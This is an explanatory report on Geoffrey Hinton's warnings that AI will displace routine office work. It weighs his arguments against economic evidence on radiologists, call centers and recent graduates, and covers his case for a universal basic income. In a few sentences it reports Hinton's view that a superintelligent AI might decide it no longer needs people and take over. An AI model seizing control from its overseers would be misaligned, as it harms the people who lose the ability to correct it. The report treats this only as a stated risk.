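# Geoffrey Hinton on AI job displacement, inequality and universal basic income

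## Hinton and his warnings about work

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist and cognitive psychologist who has spent about fifty years working on artificial neural networks, the technology behind today's chatbots. These programs are loosely modelled on the brain and learn by adjusting the strength of the connections between simple units. In *Geoffrey Hinton*, a short interview for *Scientific American*, Callaway (2026) introduces him as a professor at the University of Toronto who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for this work. Since 2023 he has spent much of his time warning about AI, including its effects on work. He expects machines to take over most routine office jobs and the rich to collect most of the gains. He thinks a universal basic income would keep people fed but would not restore their sense of being useful.

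People listen to Hinton partly because he was right about neural networks, which for decades few researchers expected to succeed. In 2012 he and two of his students, Ilya Sutskever and Alex Krizhevsky, produced AlexNet, a network that recognised objects in photographs far better than its rivals. The three set up a company and auctioned it to Google, where Hinton worked for ten years. Sutskever later helped found OpenAI, which developed ChatGPT.

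Hinton left Google in the spring of 2023. Headlines such as CBS News' *"Godfather of artificial intelligence" leaves Google* and Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* tied his departure to his wish to speak about AI's risks. Two years later, he told the British entrepreneur Steven Bartlett on the podcast The Diary of a CEO that he left mainly because he was 75 and wanted to retire (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025). He was also making more mistakes when he programmed. He said he chose the exact timing so that he could speak freely at a conference at MIT. Google had encouraged him to stay and work on AI safety, but he felt that people who work for a big company censor themselves.

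Hinton is not an economist, and his expertise in neural networks does not make him an authority on labour markets. It helps him judge how well a neural network will write a letter, but how many letter-writers an employer will then keep depends on demand, wages, law and management. His evidence in interviews is informal: a relative's job, a magazine article about graduates who cannot find work, comparisons with the Industrial Revolution. He is fairly open about the limits of his knowledge. When Bartlett told him that the International Monetary Fund had called for policies to prevent mass disruption, Hinton asked whether it had said what the policies should look like, and added that it was "not obvious what to do about it".

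*Mundane intellectual labor* is Hinton's phrase for routine mental work, such as answering complaint letters, staffing a call center or doing a paralegal's tasks. In this report, *job displacement* means the loss of jobs because machines do the work. It includes openings that employers never fill, because layoff counts leave out graduates who cannot get a first job. A *universal basic income* (UBI) is a regular cash payment to every citizen or adult, whatever their income and whether or not they work.

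### Joblessness among the risks he names

On Bartlett's podcast, Hinton separated the risks of people misusing AI from the risk that AI becomes far more intelligent than people and decides it does not need them. He said that misuse accounts for most of the risks "and all of the short term risks". In the first group, he discussed cyberattacks, engineered viruses, corrupted elections, social media feeds that push people towards extremes, weapons that choose their own targets, and then joblessness.

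"Misuse" is an odd word for joblessness, because a company that buys an AI system and dismisses half its call center is using the product as the seller intended. No criminal or hostile state need be involved. Hinton made a similar point about autonomous weapons, which worry him even if they do precisely what their builders want. It is more accurate to say that he counts joblessness among the harms that arise from how people use AI. On that reading, any remedy lies with employers and governments rather than in changes to the AI systems themselves.

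Hinton is also surer of job displacement than of the danger he is best known for warning about, that AI could wipe out humanity. Near the end of the podcast, Bartlett asked whether huge job displacement was more probable than not. Hinton said it "definitely" was, and that he would be terrified if he worked in a call center. He said he often puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 10 to 20%, but "that's just gut", and nobody has a method for estimating it. He placed himself between two positions he found extreme. Yann LeCun, a fellow pioneer of neural networks, thinks people will always stay in control, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, is confident that superhuman AI would kill everyone.

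Hinton talks less about mass unemployment than about an AI takeover, though he considers unemployment more likely. He told Bartlett that he concentrates on the takeover risk because so many people doubt that it is real, and he has since given another reason. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports an October 2026 interview in which he told the *Guardian* that he was pointing to a serious risk, not making a specific prediction, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. If AI takes over, he said, "you don't get a second chance". Governments would still have time to respond to mass unemployment, however miserable it was.

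In Hinton's answer about joblessness, the phrase "more probable than not" and the word "huge" were Bartlett's, and neither man said how many jobs "huge" meant. Asked for a time frame, Hinton said only that it was beginning to happen already, and cited an article in *The Atlantic* on graduates' trouble finding jobs, part of which "may be" due to AI. His answer followed a question about threats to human happiness, which is why he called joblessness "fairly urgent" and "short term" and went straight on to people's need for purpose. The answer does not cover his broader claim that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at almost everything, would leave no kind of work that people do better. That claim depends on a technology he guessed was 10 to 20 years away, though he allowed that it might take 50.

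### What he has said about work, 2023 to 2026

Work was a minor theme in Hinton's first warnings. He announced his resignation in the *New York Times* on 1 May 2023 and told the BBC the next day that chatbots might soon be more intelligent than people (Fortune, 2023). His concerns that week were the speed of progress and the race between companies. On jobs, he told the *Times* little more than that AI takes away drudge work and might take away more. He also offered no programme, and MIT Sloan quoted him as saying of AI's dangers in general, "I wish I had a nice, simple solution I could push, but I don't." At the time, he called himself a socialist, and Senator Bernie Sanders was among those who contacted him after he resigned (The Decoder, 2023).

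A year later, jobs had moved up Hinton's list of concerns. In May 2024 he told *Newsnight*, the BBC's current-affairs programme, that he was very worried about AI taking large numbers of mundane jobs, and said he had recommended a universal basic income to people in Downing Street.

Hinton gave his fullest account of the subject on the podcast The Diary of a CEO in June 2025. He explained why he thinks AI differs from earlier technologies, which jobs he would avoid, why he expects the gap between rich and poor to widen, and why he considers a universal basic income only "a good start". Most of his later remarks on the subject repeat parts of that interview.

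That September, Hinton told the *Financial Times* to expect "massive unemployment and a huge rise in profits". Storyboard18's *‘Godfather of AI’ Hinton predicts AI could unleash 'mass unemployment'* (2025) relayed these words along with his exception for healthcare, where more efficient doctors could treat more people. In June he had said of mundane intellectual labor that "AI is just going to replace everybody". In the *Financial Times* interview, he said that "rich people are going to use AI to replace workers" (quoted in Ma, 2026). The forecast was much the same, but he now held rich people responsible for it. A few weeks later, he told Bloomberg's audience of investors that the big technology companies were counting on replacing labor to earn back what they had spent.

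In a public conversation with Sanders at Georgetown University in November 2025, Hinton stressed that people who lose their jobs to AI may find no other jobs, since a sufficiently capable system could do those too. On CNN at the end of December, he made a rare dated prediction, saying that in 2026 AI would become able to replace many jobs beyond call centers.

Hinton's 2026 interviews have mostly been about subjects other than work, including cyberattacks, American politics and control over systems smarter than people. He discussed employment on 6 October on Smart Girl Dumb Questions, a general-interest podcast hosted by Nayeema Raza, and again in the *Guardian* on 3 November, in an interview mainly about attacks on power grids and banks. TechRadar's *‘It might be that we would have been better off’* highlighted his fear of "a huge gap between rich and poor" and of "society being torn apart".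 According to EconoTimes' *Hinton Warns AI Could Brown Out Power Grids and Disrupt Finance*, he named unemployment among the dangers but also held out the prospect of "radical abundance".

Hinton's central forecast has changed less over these three and a half years than the headlines suggest. Since *Newsnight* he has said that routine mental work will disappear and that the people who lose it will not share in the gains. He now pays more attention to who replaces workers with AI and to how inequality affects a society. Some of this shift probably reflects who was questioning him, since a financial newspaper will ask about profits and a senator who has campaigned against inequality for decades will ask about workers.

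### How reliable the record is

Hinton has written no paper or book on employment in which he commits himself to figures. Almost everything above comes from interviews, in which he answered questions he had not chosen and seldom gave a number or a date. His answers are good evidence of what he believes and roughly how strongly, but they do not show what share of jobs he expects to disappear or what unemployment rate would prove him wrong.

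On 21 October 2026, eight days after the *Guardian* interview, *El País* ran a headline in which Hinton put the chance that AI will destroy humanity at 1%. *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI* (Alpañés, 2026) came out of a science festival in Tenerife. It seems likelier that he was answering a narrower question than that he had changed his estimate by a factor of ten or more in eight days. The headline gives neither a period nor a condition, so it is not enough to justify quoting 1% as his new estimate.

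News articles also repeat Hinton's older remarks, which can make them look new. Ma's article in *Fortune*, dated 12 January 2026, repeats a prediction Hinton made to the *Financial Times* the previous September. Ma says so in the text, but a reader who saw only the headline could easily count one interview as two and conclude that Hinton was growing more insistent.

A full transcript is the best protection against all this, since it keeps the question next to the answer, but The Singju Post's transcript of The Diary of a CEO contains errors. Bartlett says that he will play a clip of Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, answering a question about what careers to recommend to one's children. The transcript then attributes most of Musk's reply to Hinton and a few fragments to Bartlett. As a result, "Hinton" advises young people to follow their hearts, mentions the blood, sweat and tears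 he put into building companies, and talks of needing a "deliberate suspension of disbelief" to stay motivated. Hinton's actual advice, a few lines earlier, was to become a plumber. Smaller errors are easier to spot. Hinton's ancestor, the logician George Boole, becomes "George Ball", and a remark about unequal societies has people living in "rural communities" where Hinton almost certainly said "walled". It is safer to check any quotation from the page against the recording.

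The least reliable accounts are thirdhand summaries, which are common in Chinese coverage of the 2026 interviews. One example is *辛顿说失业是AI巨头赚钱的副作用，这是真的吗？* (新浪财经 [Sina Finance], 2026), whose title translates as "Hinton says unemployment is a side effect of AI giants making money. Is this true?" The article takes the remark attributed to Hinton from another website's report and interprets it at length without quoting him. It is labelled at the foot of the page as AI-generated.

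## Why he expects AI to replace routine office work

Hinton's case that AI will replace office workers takes up only a few minutes of his conversation with Bartlett, and he made it in pieces, as the questions came. It has four premises:

1. Machines made muscle power nearly worthless, and AI is doing the same to routine mental work.
2. One person with an AI assistant can do the work of several people.
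3. In most jobs, demand will not grow enough to keep the others employed.
4. New jobs will not absorb them, because AI could do those too unless they need a high level of skill.

Hinton's argument depends most on his claim about new jobs, for which he gives the least evidence. Without that claim, he argues only that many offices will need fewer people. Many occupations have shrunk before without causing mass unemployment.

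### Muscles and routine mental work

Hinton told Bartlett that mundane intellectual labor is now "like having strong muscles", according to The Singju Post's transcript. Muscle power is indeed cheap. A laborer can sustain about 75 watts, or 0.6 kilowatt-hours over an eight-hour day, and an American household pays roughly ten cents for that much electricity from the grid.

Even so, removal firms, roofers and hospitals still pay people to lift things, because those workers also bring dexterity, sight and judgment, which kept their value after machines replaced much of the raw power. Similarly, drafting a letter may become nearly free while employers still pay someone to ring the ward, find out what happened and take responsibility for the reply. The comparison is good evidence that one part of office work will get very cheap, but a worker's prospects also depend on the other parts.

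*Hinton最新访谈* (2026), the Chinese business site 虎嗅网's account of Hinton's October interview with Raza, lists junior programming, data analysis and compiling material among the first tasks that AI will automate. These tasks have clear inputs and outputs, and people do them entirely on a computer. Some jobs involve few other tasks. The account mixes Hinton's views with its writer's commentary, so the list may not be entirely his.

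### A person using AI

Bartlett asked Hinton about the popular slogan that AI won't take your job, but a human using AI will. Hinton agreed and added that for many jobs "you need far fewer people".

People usually offer the slogan as reassurance, with the implied advice to learn the tools. That may be good advice for any one worker trying to keep a job, but it doesn't change how many jobs remain, which is Hinton's concern. He roughly estimated that a person with an AI assistant could do what ten people did before. If an office has a fixed amount of work, it would then need only one of those ten people, even if all of them learned to use the assistant.

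### The complaint letters

Hinton's main example is his niece, who answers letters of complaint to a health service. She used to spend 25 minutes reading each one, thinking about a reply and writing it. Now she scans the complaint into a chatbot, checks the draft and occasionally asks for a revision. The whole process takes five minutes. She can answer five times as many letters, so Hinton concludes that the service needs "five times fewer of her".

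Employment equals total output divided by output per worker. If output per worker rises by a factor of *k* and demand for the output rises by a factor of *q*, employment changes by a factor of *q/k*. In the niece's case, *k* is 5. If the number of complaints stays the same, *q* is 1, and the service needs a fifth as many workers.

Cheaper work can also attract more demand, and economists measure how much with the price elasticity of demand, written here as *e*. If the price falls by 1%, people buy about *e*% more. Suppose that *e* is the same at every price and that prices fall in line with costs. A fivefold gain in productivity (output per hour of work) then cuts the price to a fifth and raises demand by a factor of 5^*e*. In general, employment changes by *k*^(*e*−1):

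| Elasticity *e* | Demand, as a multiple of before | Employment, as a multiple of before |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.24 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 11.2 | 2.24 |

An occupation shrinks if *e* is below 1 and grows if *e* is above 1, however large the gain in productivity. Hinton's claim that demand will not rescue most jobs implies that *e* is below 1 for most office work. He gave no figures for this and stated it as an opinion: "But most jobs, I think, are not like that." *Fortune* omits "I think" from the quotation in *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says this sector will be safe* (Burleigh, 2025).

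The table also understates job losses because it treats wages as the only cost. If wages make up half the cost of a service and the rest stays fixed, a fivefold gain in productivity lowers the price only to 60% of its original level. At *e* = 1, demand then rises by two thirds and employment falls to a third. Elasticity would have to be above 3 to save all the jobs. If a company keeps the savings as profit instead of cutting its prices, the productivity gain doesn't increase demand at all.

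Demand for replies to complaint letters is highly inelastic. Patients pay nothing for a reply, so making replies cheaper to produce does not attract more customers. The number of letters could still rise because patients have chatbots too, and more of them may complain once it takes two minutes. If complaints doubled, the service would need 40% of its old staff instead of 20%.

The example illustrates the mechanism well, but it is only Hinton's account of his niece's job. He said the health service "will" need fewer people, but did not say it had let anyone go.

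### Why he makes an exception for healthcare

Hinton expects doctors to fare better because demand for healthcare is elastic, meaning that it grows strongly when the service gets cheaper. If AI made doctors five times as efficient, he said, "we could all have five times as much healthcare for the same price". In the formula, *q* and *k* would both be 5, giving an elasticity of exactly 1. Spending would stay the same and every doctor would keep a job.

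He supported this by saying that people always want more healthcare. The Singju Post reports him as adding, in a separate sentence, that there is no cost to it. Burleigh's version, that patients want more "if there's no cost to it", makes better sense. It also shows a weakness in the argument, since wanting a lot of free care is different from wanting much more care when prices fall.

The RAND Health Insurance Experiment, the best-known experiment on how demand for medical care responds to price, found a weak response. In the 1970s and early 1980s, researchers randomly assigned American families to insurance plans under which they paid different shares of their medical bills. They estimated the elasticity at about 0.2. If productivity rose fivefold, that elasticity would leave only 28% of the jobs.

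Hinton may still be right about doctors. Where a public health service has a fixed budget and a long queue, more efficient doctors can treat more of the waiting patients without anyone lowering a price. This protects jobs as long as the queue lasts and the government maintains the budget. The RAND families were also responding to their own bills, and cheaper diagnosis might lead to kinds of treatment that nobody could buy at the time. None of this applies to Hinton's niece, although she works in healthcare too, because the effect on jobs depends on demand for the particular task, and people do not want five times as many replies to complaints.

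### When letters fill half the day

The fall from five workers to one assumes that the niece only answers letters. Suppose instead that letters take half her day, and that meetings, phone calls and chasing records, which AI does not speed up, take the other half. With AI, the letters would take a fifth as long, or 10% of the day, so all her work would take 60% of the original hours. An office of five would need three people.

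If a task takes up a share *s* of the working day and AI makes it *k* times faster, the hours needed fall to 1 − *s* + *s/k* of the original. Once *k* is large, increasing it further saves little time. Even a chatbot that answered complaints instantly would leave the niece with half a day's work. Further job losses would have to come from AI taking over the meetings and phone calls.

Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* objects to forecasts like Hinton's mainly on the grounds that most jobs are "bundles of tasks" that people must perform together. It takes this description from *Messy Jobs*, a 2026 book by the economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu. Radiologists, for instance, do more than read scans. The economists think it matters whether an employer can separate the automated task from the rest. A manager can easily send all complaint letters to one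 desk, but it is harder to separate out a task that depends on what the same person learned in a meeting an hour earlier.

According to 虎嗅网, Hinton used GPT, OpenAI's model, in his own research to test a 30-year-old idea for an algorithm. GPT designed an experiment, ran the code and reported the results within minutes, work that used to take about a week. Hinton still chose the idea and judged what the results meant. A researcher in his position is likely to run more experiments, so demand for his time may not fall.

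The objection weakens as AI systems improve and take over more of the bundle of tasks. Much of Hinton's forecast could also be right even if the objection holds. Losing two jobs in five would still be a disaster for complaint departments, and some of the work he names, such as answering routine calls in a call center, is largely one task repeated all day.

### Cash machines and ditches

Hinton thinks AI is more like the machines of the Industrial Revolution than like cash machines. Those earlier machines dig ditches so much better than people that nobody can make a living with a shovel. He raised the standard counterexample himself, saying that when banks installed cash machines, many tellers kept their jobs and "just got to do more interesting things".

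The usual figures on bank tellers come from the economist James Bessen's *Toil and Technology* (2015). Between 1988 and 2004, the average urban branch in the United States went from 20 tellers to 13. Over the same period, the number of urban branches rose by 43%, partly because they had become cheaper to run and partly because states and Congress were lifting old limits on where banks could open them. Together, these changes imply that the total number of tellers in urban branches fell by about 7%. Nationwide, teller numbers held up.

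Anyone who cites tellers as proof that automation spares jobs is leaving out the decline since around 2010. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted roughly 550,000 tellers in 2010 and about 350,000 in 2023. Customers had moved to banking online and on their phones, and banks closed branches. The cash machine took over one of a teller's tasks, so customers still had a reason to visit the branch, but phone banking removed much of that reason.

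Ditch digging is the better analogy for an occupation that consists almost entirely of one task, but it works against Hinton's argument for mass unemployment. The excavator ended most digging by hand, and the people who would have dug found work driving excavators, in factories and eventually in offices. Hinton told Bartlett that past technologies "didn't lead to joblessness". His analogy shows how a kind of work can vanish, but to predict mass unemployment he also needs a reason why displaced workers won't find other jobs this time.

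### Whether new work will appear

Economists have a detailed account of how displaced workers found new jobs in the past. In *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015), David Autor of MIT argued that automating some tasks often makes the remaining human ones more valuable, and that people buy new things as they grow richer. With Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller, he later found that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. Few people in 1940 could have predicted those jobs, so our inability to name the jobs of 2050 is weak evidence that new ones won't appear.

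In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argued that automation displaces workers from existing tasks, while new tasks in which people have the advantage bring them back. They estimated that the two effects roughly cancelled out in the United States from 1947 to 1987, at nearly 0.5% of labor demand a year each. Over the next thirty years, displacement rose to about 0.7% a year and the effect of new tasks fell to about 0.35%. These estimates give no guarantee that new work will always arrive in time, and they show that the balance was already shifting against workers before ChatGPT.

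Hinton argues that AI differs in kind from earlier machines. If it can do all mundane intellectual labor, he asked, "what new jobs is it going to create?" A person would have to be "very skilled to have a job that it couldn't just do". This is a serious argument because the historical record comes from machines that each did a narrow range of things. People took the new tasks because they could learn them and the machines could not. A general-purpose AI might learn a new task before a displaced worker had finished retraining for it.

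Similar predictions have failed before. According to the Chicago Booth Review article, Herbert Simon, another Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, predicted in 1965 that machines would do "any work a man can do" within 20 years. Those machines weren't built in that time, so his failed prediction is little evidence of what would happen to employment if they were. Today's systems already do much of what he had in mind.

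A bigger problem is that Hinton's premise leaves a lot of room for other work. It covers only mental labor, and he has recommended plumbing, so new jobs could be physical while robots remain clumsy. Customers may also insist on a person for some services. Burleigh quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, saying that people would not want a robot nurse. Employers also consider cost as well as ability. If computing power is scarce, it may be more profitable to use AI for the most valuable work and hire people for other tasks, even ones AI could do better.

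Hinton has not estimated how many people these openings could employ, or at what wages. Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) models the extreme case, an economy in which AI can do all the work that matters for growth. People can still find jobs, but their pay cannot exceed the cost of the computing power that would replace them. Hinton would then be wrong about jobs but right that people had lost most of their economic value. For the nearer future, in which AI does routine office work well and many other things badly, he argues from what AI will be able to do and has offered no evidence on how quickly new work appears.

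### Huang's case for more jobs

Jensen Huang argued the opposite through much of 2026, when he was chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. He resigned on 12 November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). In June he told Bloomberg that talk of AI reducing jobs was "complete nonsense" and that companies were employing more software engineers because of AI (Phillips, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says AI Job Losses Are Complete Nonsense*, 2026). By late August he was more measured and told Fox Business: "Some jobs will be eliminated. Many new jobs will be created."

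Jensen Huang's case draws on the historical pattern that Autor describes and on construction jobs. Fore (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says AI will create 'hundreds of thousands'*, quotes him on the chip plants, computer plants and data centers that need electricians, plumbers and technicians. These jobs can pay well. At a planned data center in Piketon, Ohio, the developer advertised a project manager's post at $140,000 to $170,000, in an area where the median household earns about $55,000.

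The jobs Huang promises are few compared with the number Hinton expects to disappear. About 18 million Americans work in office and administrative support, so losing a tenth of those jobs would put 1.8 million people out of work, several times the "hundreds of thousands" of jobs that Huang promises. Many of the construction jobs will end when the buildings are finished. Huang also had a financial interest in the argument, since Nvidia sells the chips that go inside the buildings, and Fore notes that the company had committed up to $105 billion to the Piketon project.

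Jensen Huang distinguishes between a job's tasks and its purpose, according to the Chinese news item *黄仁勋驳斥AI教父辛顿* ("Jensen Huang rebuts AI godfather Hinton", 快科技, 2026). Even if AI writes 90% of the code, he reportedly said, a software engineer's purpose is still to invent products and solve problems. The item predicts a net gain in jobs but concedes that some workers may lose tasks, income or bargaining power before new openings appear. It is unclear whether Huang or the writer made that concession.

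A job can keep its purpose while the employer needs fewer people to fulfil it. The health service answers complaints to treat patients fairly, and it may manage that with a fifth of the staff. Huang's argument works for software if companies want vastly more of it as it gets cheaper, which would put *e* above 1. That is plausible, and Hinton already makes the same exception for doctors. Each man would need to show that most office work resembles his example, which is software for Huang and complaint letters for Hinton.

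Huang also thinks the warnings themselves do harm. In *Enough predictions*, Scribner (2026) reports that Huang worries young people will skip college because they expect AI to take the jobs they would train for. That is a reason to be careful with forecasts, but it doesn't affect whether Hinton's forecast is true.

Hinton's best answer to Huang on jobs is still the one he gave Bartlett a year before Huang's interviews. He acknowledged that earlier technologies had created new jobs but said he did not expect AI to. His published answer to Huang in October, as Constantin reports it, was about other dangers and did not address employment. The remark about profits that 新浪财经 attributes to him concerns AI companies' motives, not the number of jobs.

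## How his forecasts for particular jobs have fared

Hinton's best-known forecast about a job had a deadline, which has now passed. At a machine-learning conference in Toronto in 2016, he said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning, the kind of neural network he pioneered, would outperform them within five years. In the fuller quotation in Chicago Booth Review, he also said, "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already." The forecast could therefore be checked in 2021 or, at the latest, in 2026. His later warnings about call centers, paralegals and graduates have no dates, so the evidence can support or weaken them but can't yet refute them.

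### Radiologists

The United States has about 10% more active radiologists than it had a decade ago, the economist Christoph Herpfer told Quiroz-Gutierrez for *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (2026). A recruiting platform counted 7,469 vacancies in May 2026, including 1,470 that had been open for more than 60 days. Average pay rose 9% in 2025, to $571,000. The Mayo Clinic's radiology staff grew by 55% after Hinton's forecast, to more than 400, according to Lohr's *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (2025).

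Hinton was more accurate about the technology. Knowable Magazine describes AI that matches or exceeds physicians' performance in radiology, and the American College of Radiology lists more than 500 imaging products that regulators have cleared. But in Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025), Deena Mousa reports that a model's performance can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from hospitals where it wasn't trained. Most models also detect only one condition in one type of image, so a radiologist would need dozens of them for a day's work.

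Hinton has twice corrected his forecast about radiologists. In May 2025 he told Lohr by email that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about timing but not direction. In June 2026 he told the podcast Big Technology that it was "a bad prediction" and gave two other reasons why, according to the transcript *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026). The first was that demand for healthcare is elastic, so reading scans faster leads to more scans. The second was that he had misunderstood the job, because he had based his idea of a radiologist on a former student who didn't much like people and spent his days interpreting scans.

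He also remembered the forecast as "just a lecture at a hospital" and not a public statement, but the clip shows him on stage at the conference. The economist Joshua Gans was in the audience and noticed that nobody on the panel objected. Hinton may have been thinking of another occasion, since he repeated the forecast to Mukherjee (2017), in *AI versus MD*, and added that he had told a hospital the same thing and "it did not go down too well". He made the forecast at least three times, so he presumably meant it.

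A rough calculation helps show whether Hinton's biggest mistake was about timing, the scope of the job or demand. Mousa cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images. If AI had taken over all of that work, hospitals would have needed 64% as many radiologist hours for the same patients. Fortune (2026) reports that caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, which would raise that figure to 80%. On those numbers, radiology would have lost a fifth of its jobs. The loss could well be larger, since the 36% is an average that includes radiologists who mostly teach or perform procedures.

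Radiology grew instead, mainly because radiologists are still reading the scans. Hinton's biggest error was therefore timing, and the explanation he gave for it in 2025 is better than the one he gave in 2026. The delay has both technical and legal causes. Medicare and Medicaid, the American public insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read. Many malpractice insurers refuse to cover diagnoses that software makes alone.

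Radiologists could still keep their jobs once AI reads most scans if demand for imaging grows by about 56%, enough to make up for the lost reading time. That much growth is plausible, since the use of imaging per insured American rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008, as hospitals replaced film with digital images and results came back faster. But it is hard to attribute much of the recent growth in demand to AI, because the population was ageing and more people had insurance.

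Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists was wrong mainly because he misjudged the scope of their job. Gans separates his prediction that AI would take over diagnosis, which was within his expertise, from this advice, which was not. Even if he had been right about reading scans, it would not have followed that hospitals could do without radiologists, who also choose the scan, advise the surgeon and take responsibility for the result. A young doctor writing in The New Republic knew at least a few people who chose other careers because of predictions like Hinton's, and the country then ran short of radiologists.

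Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, but he no longer gives a date. Asked whether there would be more radiologists or fewer, he said he didn't know.

Some recent coverage extends the story of Hinton's forecast about radiologists to a different job. In *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, a commentary written with Patrick O'Donnell, Jones (2026) reports that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 600 fewer radiologic technologists than a labor market of its size normally has. Technologists operate the scanners, and radiologists interpret the images. Hinton made no forecast about technologists, so their shortage isn't evidence that he was wrong.

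Gans thinks that because radiology was an obvious target for AI and is still healthy, people should worry less about other jobs. That is some comfort to other licensed professions with long queues of customers, but less to call-center workers, because no law requires a person to answer a question about a phone bill.

### Call centers and paralegals

In June 2025, Hinton told Bartlett that paralegals were "not going to be needed for very long". A year later he described call-center staff to Big Technology as poorly trained and badly paid, and said "AI will replace all of them". He argued that people won't make many more calls about their bills just because the calls get cheaper to answer.

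Some companies have made cuts on the scale Hinton has in mind. Bartlett told him about the unnamed head of a well-known company that had shrunk from just over 7,000 employees to 3,600 by June 2025, with AI agents handling 80% of its customer-service inquiries. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, said in September 2025 that he had cut the customer-support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its chatbot did the work of 700 human agents, but it began recruiting people again in 2025 because the quality of service had suffered.

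Big Technology's interviewer raised a different objection with Hinton. Companies that sell AI for customer service report that it handles simple requests, such as password resets, and that the remaining calls get longer because staff have time to solve harder problems. If AI took 60% of calls and the rest became twice as long, a call center would still need 80% of its staff. But the vendors have a commercial interest in saying this, and a manager who wants to save money can keep the calls short.

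The best broad evidence comes from *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), in which Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records of their pay and hours. The workers came from 11 exposed occupations, including customer support, office clerks and legal professionals. Chatbots had made no measurable difference to pay or hours, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 1%. The data stop in 2024, before AI agents could handle many calls from start to finish. Hinton's claim about call centers looks right for some employers, but the evidence so far falls far short of "all of them". There is even less evidence about paralegals.

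### New graduates

Hinton's suggestion that AI "may be" part of the reason graduates struggle to find work is the most carefully studied of his claims.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used monthly records up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest American payroll software provider. They grouped occupations by AI exposure, a measure of how closely a job's tasks match what AI can do. They compared employment trends for workers aged 22 to 25 in more and less exposed occupations, allowing for shocks that hit a whole firm. Employment for these young workers fell by 16% in the more exposed occupations relative to the less exposed ones, while experienced workers' employment held steady. The declines were concentrated where AI automates tasks instead of helping people do them, and they persisted when the economists excluded technology companies.

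The 16% decline is relative to employment in less exposed occupations, so it does not mean that 16% of these young people lost their jobs. If two occupations each started with 100 young workers and the less exposed one grew to 110, the more exposed one would have about 92.

The economists revised *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* in August 2026 with data up to June. In *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”*, an article on the difficulties of young jobseekers, 冷眸 (2026) reports that the gap had widened from about 15% in July 2025 to 19% on a simpler descriptive measure. Employers had mostly hired fewer beginners rather than firing them. 冷眸 adds that AI now handles the searches, first drafts and spreadsheets through which beginners used to develop judgment, so an employer who saves money on juniors today may lack experienced staff later.

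The revision also makes the finding look less secure. The gap shrinks after adjusting for education, and part of it opened before generative AI was in wide use. It is larger in ADP's data than in some national surveys. With improved data, the results depend more on how the economists adjust for changes in each firm's overall hiring. They found no sign of displacement across the whole economy and do not present the 19% as a causal estimate. Slashdot's headline, *AI Is Hitting Entry-Level Jobs Hardest, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), is stronger than that evidence supports. Brynjolfsson is now tracking entry-level work with ADP on a live dashboard, Lichtenberg reports in *'It's not going away'* (2026).

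Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for the same damage in the Current Population Survey, the household survey behind the official unemployment rate. They found no spike in recent graduates' unemployment in June, July and August 2026 compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but that wider measure showed no significant increase either.

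Both studies could be right. A graduate who can't get a junior programming job and works in a café instead is not in an exposed occupation, but isn't unemployed either. Household surveys also interview few recent graduates in any one month, so they can miss a modest change. Together, the studies suggest that fewer young people are getting into exposed occupations and that most of those who don't are finding something else to do, so Hinton was about right to say "may be".

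### Low unemployment and weak hiring

US unemployment was only 4.0% in November 2026, but payrolls shrank by 6,000 that month, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimated that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the pre-pandemic trend had continued, as Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The two organizations attribute the gap to people never being hired, with AI as a possible cause.

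Unemployment can stay low despite weak hiring if few people lose their jobs. If a share *s* of workers become unemployed each month and a share *f* of the unemployed find work, the unemployment rate settles at *s*/(*s* + *f*). With *s* at 1.2% and *f* at 28.8%, the rate is 4%. If fewer layoffs reduce *s* to 1% and slower hiring reduces *f* to 24%, it is still 4%. People with jobs hardly notice the difference, but those without one search for longer, and many of them are young. The rate excludes anyone who has stopped looking for work, and a graduate working in a café counts as employed.

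Layoff counts miss much of what Hinton is worried about. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with roughly 1.7 million layoffs and dismissals nationwide in an ordinary month. A company might blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or avoid mentioning AI for fear of bad publicity.

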